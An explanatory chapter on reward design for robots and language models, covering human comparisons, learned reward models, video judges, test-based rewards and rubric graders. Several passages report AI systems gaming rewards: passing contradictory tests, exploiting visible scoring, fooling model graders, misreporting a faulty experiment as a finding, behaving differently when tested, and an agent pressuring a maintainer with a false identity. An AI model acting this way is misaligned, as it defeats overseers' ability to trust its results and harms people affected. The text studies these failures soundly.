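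### What the judge cannot see

A judge who watches a video can evaluate only what the camera shows. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on screen, so the people judging it approved. The researchers noticed the problem and so were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

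People also can't see effort or force. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their simulated robots' standard rewards because people couldn't see torque. The agents therefore had no reason to move gently unless violent movement looked bad. The itch-scratching arm in the last section posed the same problem.

Short clips also leave out consequences. A two-second clip of a robot holding a whisk over a pan shows little about the egg it will serve eight minutes later. To choose between two such clips, a judge has to predict how each attempt will turn out, which requires some knowledge of cooking.

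People also disagree more about an agent's manner than about whether it succeeded. The two raters in the last section did, with a correlation of 0.54 for manner and 0.83 for success. Manner still matters to the people affected by the result. In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people watched videos of a robot and said in their own words what should change. Some asked for a different goal, while others wanted the same task done differently, with comments such as "Way too fast." A language model turned each comment into a new reward program.

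Unlike a choice between clips, a comment can give the reason for a judgment, but it still has to be translated into a correct reward formula. When the researchers left out the step that interprets comments in context, policies often had high success rates because the program had barely changed the old reward. The robot succeeded at a task that the person had asked it to change, so the success rate didn't show that the comment had been ignored.

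### A reward model that stops learning

A reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people give all their judgements at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the reward model could overestimate the reward in situations nobody had judged, and the agent then learned to reach those situations.

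Fresh comparisons correct such mistakes because people see the endless rally in the next clips. DAgger applies the same remedy to action labels. In both methods, people give feedback on the states the learner actually reaches. Judging a clip is much easier than stating the right command for every joint, but someone has to keep judging clips as long as the agent is learning.

Even then, the final reward model may work only for the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze reward models after training and used them to train new agents from scratch (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023). The agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the comparisons were generated from a known reward. When the original agents practised for longer between rounds of comparisons, they did better, but new agents trained with the resulting reward models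 did worse.

The researchers suspect that the longer practice left too few examples of bad running in the data. The original agent had already become good, so most clips compared two fast runs. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model had been trained on few examples of the stages between that and running. It could therefore keep a good runner running well, but it couldn't be used to train a new agent from scratch.

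Averaging several reward models may help. In one small grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, where a single reward model sometimes assigned very high rewards by chance, and a new agent went there to collect them. Averaging five models tended to cancel these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that what works in simple settings may not work at a larger scale.

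### The right answers for the wrong reason

More comparisons don't necessarily prevent these failures. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, again generated from a known reward. The models predicted comparisons in unseen test data very accurately, but agents trained on them did badly:

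| Simulated task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it towards the back of the patient's head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. Suppose it subtracts one point for each centimetre the spoon is in front of the mouth. A spoon 10 cm in front scores −10 and one at the mouth scores 0, which is the right order. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores +10. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and sometimes behind it.

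The reward model gave the bad feeding policy an average of 277 points and a policy trained on the true reward only 124, so the learning algorithm did find behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Every comparison was also correct according to the true reward. A test set drawn from the same kinds of behaviour can't reveal such an error, because the wrong cue gives the right answer there too.

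Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved performance. But the designer has to know which inputs are relevant, and comparisons were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The reward model is also usually trained on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues question this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

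They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. The measure is *regret*, the amount of return that a clip's actions give up compared with the best possible actions. If the outcome of each action is certain, then:

regret = best value at the start − (sum of rewards in the clip + best value at the end)

Suppose a robot is five steps from a door and loses 1 point for every step, so the best total it can get is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the door, losing 2 points and ending three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away from the door, also losing 2 points but ending seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed reward is −2 in both clips, so the usual formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. If regret replaces summed reward, the formula predicts that 98% of people will choose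 the clip in which the robot approaches the door.

The researchers tested this with 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned points for reaching its destination and lost them for hitting a sheep or driving on the road. Participants first learned these rules with the points expressed as money. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Policies learned with the regret formula also tended to perform better.

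Neither formula predicted individual choices well, though. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% would also have a loss of 0.57. The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise the best actions, which is some of the knowledge they weren't supposed to need for judging behaviour.

Applying the usual formula to people who judge by regret can be less harmful than it sounds. With enough data, the model would learn to give the best action in every state a reward of 0 and worse actions negative rewards. As an earlier section explained, shaping a reward with the best policy's values has the same effect, and it leaves the best policy unchanged.

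But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. The robot that loses 1 point per step, however, would now earn 1 point per step, and it would do best by never reaching the door. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every attempt last equally long. Knox and colleagues found that, in tasks of varying length, learning with the usual formula failed catastrophically without a correction.

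### Models that judge robots from video

People can't watch every attempt a robot makes, so researchers have begun training general-purpose models to judge them. These are usually vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. The model receives a video and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed.

Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration, where halfway through the video can count as halfway through the task. It isn't clear what number to assign when a robot picks up a cup, drops it and knocks over a second one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore combine progress labels for successful videos with comparisons for the rest in *Robometer*. They assembled over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and generated the comparisons automatically, ranking successful attempts above failed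 ones, videos that match their instructions above those that don't, and videos played forwards above ones in which rewinding partly undoes the robot's progress. Adding comparisons improved the model's ability to tell good attempts from poor ones, even when it trained only on successful demonstrations.

In their survey of such methods, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that comparisons are easier to supply than calibrated scores. They also point out that a single image may not be enough to measure progress. For example, a closed drawer looks the same before the robot opens it and after the robot has put something inside and shut it.

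How well these models replace a person varies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score whole attempts from 1 to 5, then used it to improve a real robot arm's policy. They compared it with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
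|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure is a success rate over only 20 trials, but the order was the same on both tasks. Among 22 vision-language models, RoboReward had the smallest average error on human-checked videos, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Most large collections of robot videos contain few failures, so the researchers created more by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed and cutting videos short. In a smaller version of the model, leaving out these examples raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45.

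An agent trained with such a judge will learn to exploit its mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which a vision-language model often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025. With either model as the only source of reward, robots starting from random behaviour reached a 50% success rate on at most seven of 40 tasks. In most failures, predicted progress was high but true success was low.

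SOLE-R1, trained to describe in words what had changed since the previous moment before estimating progress, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its failures came more often from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave credit when things only looked right, such as when a gripper was close to an object but hadn't grasped it.

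### The wrong drawer

A rising success rate can hide a reward model's mistakes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, only the success rate rose clearly.

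They then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with altered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most of those failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than guessing.

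Training can make the policy open the wrong drawer more often even when the reward model scores the right drawer higher. The training method keeps the new policy close to the old one, with a parameter β setting how strong this restriction is. The best policy under the restriction multiplies the old probability of each outcome by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy opens the right drawer 17% of the time, opens the wrong one 14% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If these outcomes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and β = 0.5, the new policy opens the right drawer 36% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, while attempts that achieve nothing fall from 69% to 44%.

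Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict failures before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two.

They also found a fix that needs no human labels. They re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the altered images. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the altered images show no progress. The last row of the table shows the result. The fix requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it wouldn't detect a robot opening the right drawer too roughly.

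### Comparing scrambled eggs

Comparisons would remove some of the hardest parts of writing a formula for the robot at the stove. Nobody would have to set weights for browning and time, because people could say which egg they preferred. Nobody would have to decide what holding a whisk is worth either, because the learning algorithm could estimate that from judgments of the finished egg. If the robot learned to burn the underside, a person who turned the egg over would rate it lower, and later training would discourage the burning.

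Comparisons would take longer to collect for cooking an egg than for a backflip. A two-second clip shows little about how the egg turns out, so people would have to compare whole attempts. Cooking a new egg for each of 900 comparisons would take 45 hours at three minutes an egg, and tasters couldn't eat that many. Comparing videos would be quicker, but people couldn't judge taste from them.

Even if people tasted every egg, the reward model would receive only the robot's sensor data. Suppose two eggs look identical but one is far too salty. Every taster would choose the other, but a reward model given only images would have to score both the same and predict a 50% chance of either choice, however many eggs people had tasted. The robot would need a salt probe or a record of how much salt it had added, so someone would still have to realise that salt mattered before choosing the model's inputs.

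Comparisons wouldn't settle how much risk of a kitchen fire to accept for a better egg. Everyone prefers an egg without a fire, but that preference alone doesn't determine whether one fire in 10,000 breakfasts is too many. A household could answer questions about such gambles without cooking anything, as Shi and Knox suggest. Its members would also have to agree whose taste counts, because a reward model fitted to all their answers would favour the majority's taste in eggs.

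## The same two difficulties in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens are its policy. Some actions are tool calls, such as a command to search the web or run a program, and the tool's output becomes part of the text. A model working on a large software project sees only the files it has opened, so its text is an observation of a larger state.

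A finished answer is a trajectory, and an answer written by a person is a demonstration with one action label for each token. These labels are much easier to supply than labels for walking, because the writer's words are already in the form of the model's actions and don't have to be translated from one body to another.

### One essay as the right answer

A reference answer to a prompt may be only one of many good answers, just as an expert's move in Go may be only one of several good moves. For example, if a prompt asks why the Roman Republic fell, one good essay might open with the land reforms of the Gracchi brothers and another with Caesar crossing the Rubicon. If an essay has 100 places where two continuations are equally good, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, equally good essays.

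As with Go moves, the training loss doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Giving the wrong year for the crossing can raise the loss no more than replacing "crossed" with "forded".

Language models avoid one of the walker's problems. A policy that averages two footsteps may step into a hole, but a language model picks one token and continues from there, so once it has started an essay about the Gracchi, it can carry on with it. Many demonstrations can therefore teach a model what good essays have in common, even though any single demonstration is a poor standard for judging a new essay.

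Researchers have nevertheless used reference answers to compute rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming. Systems that describe code in plain language typically earn a reward for sharing words and phrases with a reference description. Suppose the reference is "Returns the largest number in the list". The incorrect description "Returns the smallest number in the list" matches six of its seven words, while the correct description "Finds the maximum of the given values" shares only the word "the".

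One system in the survey, CoaCor, avoids this comparison by rewarding a description for helping a search program find the right piece of code. This reward measures how well the description serves its purpose, so differently worded descriptions can score equally well.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, combined several of the teaching methods from earlier sections. It started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, which often continued a prompt instead of following its instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

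1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and behaviour cloning trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage.

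The first stage addresses the difficulty of finding good behaviour by chance, because a model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce two answers worth comparing. The second stage addresses both difficulties in specifying a teaching signal, because contractors can judge which of two essays is better without writing the ideal essay or a formula for essay quality. Ranking is also efficient, since ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. In the third stage, the model can learn to write answers that no contractor demonstrated.

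People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. They also couldn't mark an answer down for mistakes they didn't notice, so a false statement that sounded right could earn a high reward.

Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe current practice as supervised learning on vast amounts of internet data, followed by reinforcement learning for specialised skills such as mathematics and coding. For these skills, a program can often judge the model's answers instead of a person.

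### Answers that a program can check

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the model's program on a set of tests. The model may use any method that works, so nobody has to label the steps.

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained with reinforcement learning without first training it on demonstrations. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a required format. Its average accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers chose not to use a learned reward model, partly because the language model might learn to exploit it.

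Rewards for a correct answer are sparse, but a language model starts with far more relevant knowledge than a robot moving at random. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in 50 has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Attempts are also easy to check, so training can include many of them.

A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. As Masud and colleagues explain, this reduces the need for a separate network that estimates value. In its basic form, each attempt receives this score:

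advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

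A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. A model could simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, and it would get full reward if only the answer were checked. The trick usually fails on other fractions, so training on varied problems discourages it. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, though someone still has to state the theorem correctly.

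### How far tests reach in programming

Programming seems well suited to verifiable rewards because a computer can run the result. Masud and colleagues find that the available checks vary widely:

| Task | What a program can check | Typical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | Whether it passes tests | Test results |
| Completing unfinished code | Often little, because a fragment may not run | Measures based on reference code |
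| Describing code in words | Overlap with a reference, but not meaning | Similarity to the reference |
| Fixing a fault in a large project | Whether the repair passes tests, at a high cost | Test results, or cheaper substitutes |
| Detecting security flaws | Often nothing reliable by running the code | Agreement with human labels |

The substitutes can bring back the problem of the single right answer. The SWE-RL system avoids running tests by rewarding a repair for its similarity to a reference repair. A model that fixes the bug in a different but equally good way may therefore receive a lower reward than one that copies most of the reference but leaves out a crucial line.

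Even where tests are easy to run, designers often add rewards for partial progress. CodeRL, a system from 2022, gives −1 to a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails a test and +1 to one that passes them all. The model can't collect these rewards repeatedly within one program, as the circling boat did within one race, because each program receives only one of them. Another system, PPO-Coder, adds a bonus for programs structured like a reference program, which may favour one correct algorithm over another.

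Tests also leave out much of what people want from software. Masud and colleagues point out that a program can do what the specification asks and still be insecure, inefficient or hard to understand. Adding a score for these qualities raises the problem of choosing weights again. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for passing the tests, rates the model's reasoning from 0 to 1, and adds twice that rating. A program that fails the tests but has reasoning rated 0.9 earns 1.8 points, more than the 1.4 earned by a correct program with reasoning rated 0.2.

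Posterior-GRPO, another system in the survey, gives the reasoning reward only if the program passes its tests. With the same numbers, the failed program would earn nothing and the correct one would still earn 1.4. Masud and colleagues recommend checking the tests first whenever they are available. This stops good presentation from making up for a wrong program, but it makes the reward depend more on the tests.

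### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The tests check that the program returns "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000.

A program that only checks divisibility by 4 passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong. A program that stores the three expected answers and returns "no" for every other year also passes, but gets 2028 wrong. Both earn the same reward as a correct program.

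Adding tests usually exposes the stored answers sooner than the divisibility rule. The divisibility rule is wrong for only three years in every 400, so 100 randomly chosen years have a 53% chance of including one that exposes it. A designer who knows the rule for centuries would test 1900. The stored answers fail quickly on years outside the original tests, unless the model can see the new tests and store those answers too. Partial credit would help this program even on hidden tests, because about 76% of years aren't leap years and it returns "no" for nearly all of them.

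The first program could be an honest mistake, but storing the answers is reward hacking. A model with tools may also be able to hack the reward by changing the tests or the program that calculates the score. If it does, the reward no longer measures the model's solution.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models take shortcuts to pass tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. On one version of the benchmark, built from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the altered tests 76% of the time. Hiding the tests from the models reduced the rate to almost zero.

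A model can't earn the reward honestly on an impossible task, so the 76% figure is weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted cases of cheating on solvable tasks. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mainly software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set.

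These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have different rates. But both studies suggest that access to the scoring matters a great deal. Hiding the tests removes many opportunities to game them without requiring a better definition of the task, although it can't help if the hidden tests are incomplete.

### Rubrics and model graders

A test suite can't determine whether an essay on Rome is good, but a designer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria and the points each is worth. A *model grader*, which is another language model or a copy of the same one, checks which criteria the essay meets. The reward is the share of available points the essay earns.

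A rubric for the Roman essay might give 3 points for explaining at least two causes, 2 for accurate dates, 4 for arguing which cause mattered most and 1 for staying within 500 words. An essay that meets every criterion except the argument earns 6 of the 10 points, or 0.6. One that explains two causes and argues well, but gets a date wrong and runs too long, earns 0.7. Essays with different openings can earn full marks, so the rubric avoids the main fault of a reference answer.

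The model grader makes this practical for training. With 1,000 prompts, eight answers to each and four criteria, each round requires 32,000 grading decisions. A person spending 30 seconds on each decision would need 267 hours.

But the rubric is still a hand-written reward that uses words instead of sensor readings. Someone has to think of every important criterion and decide whether a good argument should count twice as much as accurate dates. The rubric above has no criterion for invented quotations, so an essay full of them could still earn a reward of 1.

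The grader can also misjudge whether an answer meets the criteria. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a language model decided whether another model's answers matched the reference answers. During training, the answers shrank to short stock openings with no solution, yet the grader kept marking them correct. Because the task had known answers, the errors came entirely from the grader.

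A high rubric score can also be hard to interpret when people set the standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, using the criteria it applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers warn that the models may have met mostly the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

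In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the report contained a clear finding could have given it credit. To mark the report down, the grader had to work out that the experiment was faulty, which takes some of the skill needed to design a good one.

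Models also did worse when asked to make a graphic in Epoch's style. They had many examples to work from, but Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Someone who has seen the chart can easily add "not cluttered" to a rubric, but anticipating every other way a chart might fail to communicate is harder.

Epoch's next report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. It also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a further problem for model graders. If a grader adds 2 points for a style like its own, it will score a model's draft worth 6 as an 8 and rank it above a person's draft worth 7. Training on these scores would reinforce the style rather than the quality.

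Hong's report tested models as workers, not as graders during training. A detailed rubric might reduce the bias by giving the grader specific things to check, and a different model could do the grading. Neither step is sure to remove the bias, because models from different developers may have learned to give high scores to the same kinds of writing.

### Whether better graders can close the gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are starting a research organisation that will, among other things, test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

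Models may be better at mathematics than at writing research papers because developers can train them on millions of mathematics problems with reliable rewards, but can't obtain millions of equally reliable judgments of papers. If so, reinforcement learning will keep improving verifiable skills faster than other skills. The rejected papers show that a gap exists, but a single set of results can't show that it is growing.

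Hong's results support part of this account. They suggest that similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar work on less clearly defined tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, many of which have easily checked answers. But when people graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The same reports give reasons to expect the gap to narrow. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, and its successor scored 17 points higher within a month, although the two sets of tasks may have differed. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. They expect more tasks to be done to the standard as the models improve. Better graders could help by turning more kinds of judgment into usable rewards, but the reports don't show what caused the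 gains.

Open-ended skills can therefore improve quickly without a perfect formula for quality. A better grader makes reinforcement learning useful for more kinds of work, but training also makes the model better at satisfying the grader. The grader and the model have to improve together, as the reward model and the robot did when people kept supplying new comparisons.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, doubts that this will be enough for much more capable systems. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

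In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a safety test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a software project and used a false identity to pressure its maintainer. The agent pursued its assigned task at other people's expense, which is a serious failure but not direct evidence that it had learned to deceive a grader.

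Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also quotes him as saying that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." He added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. The simulated robot that held its hand in front of the camera found the trick by trial and error, without needing to understand the people judging it. A model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being graded, so even an accurate grader may reward behaviour that does not continue afterwards.
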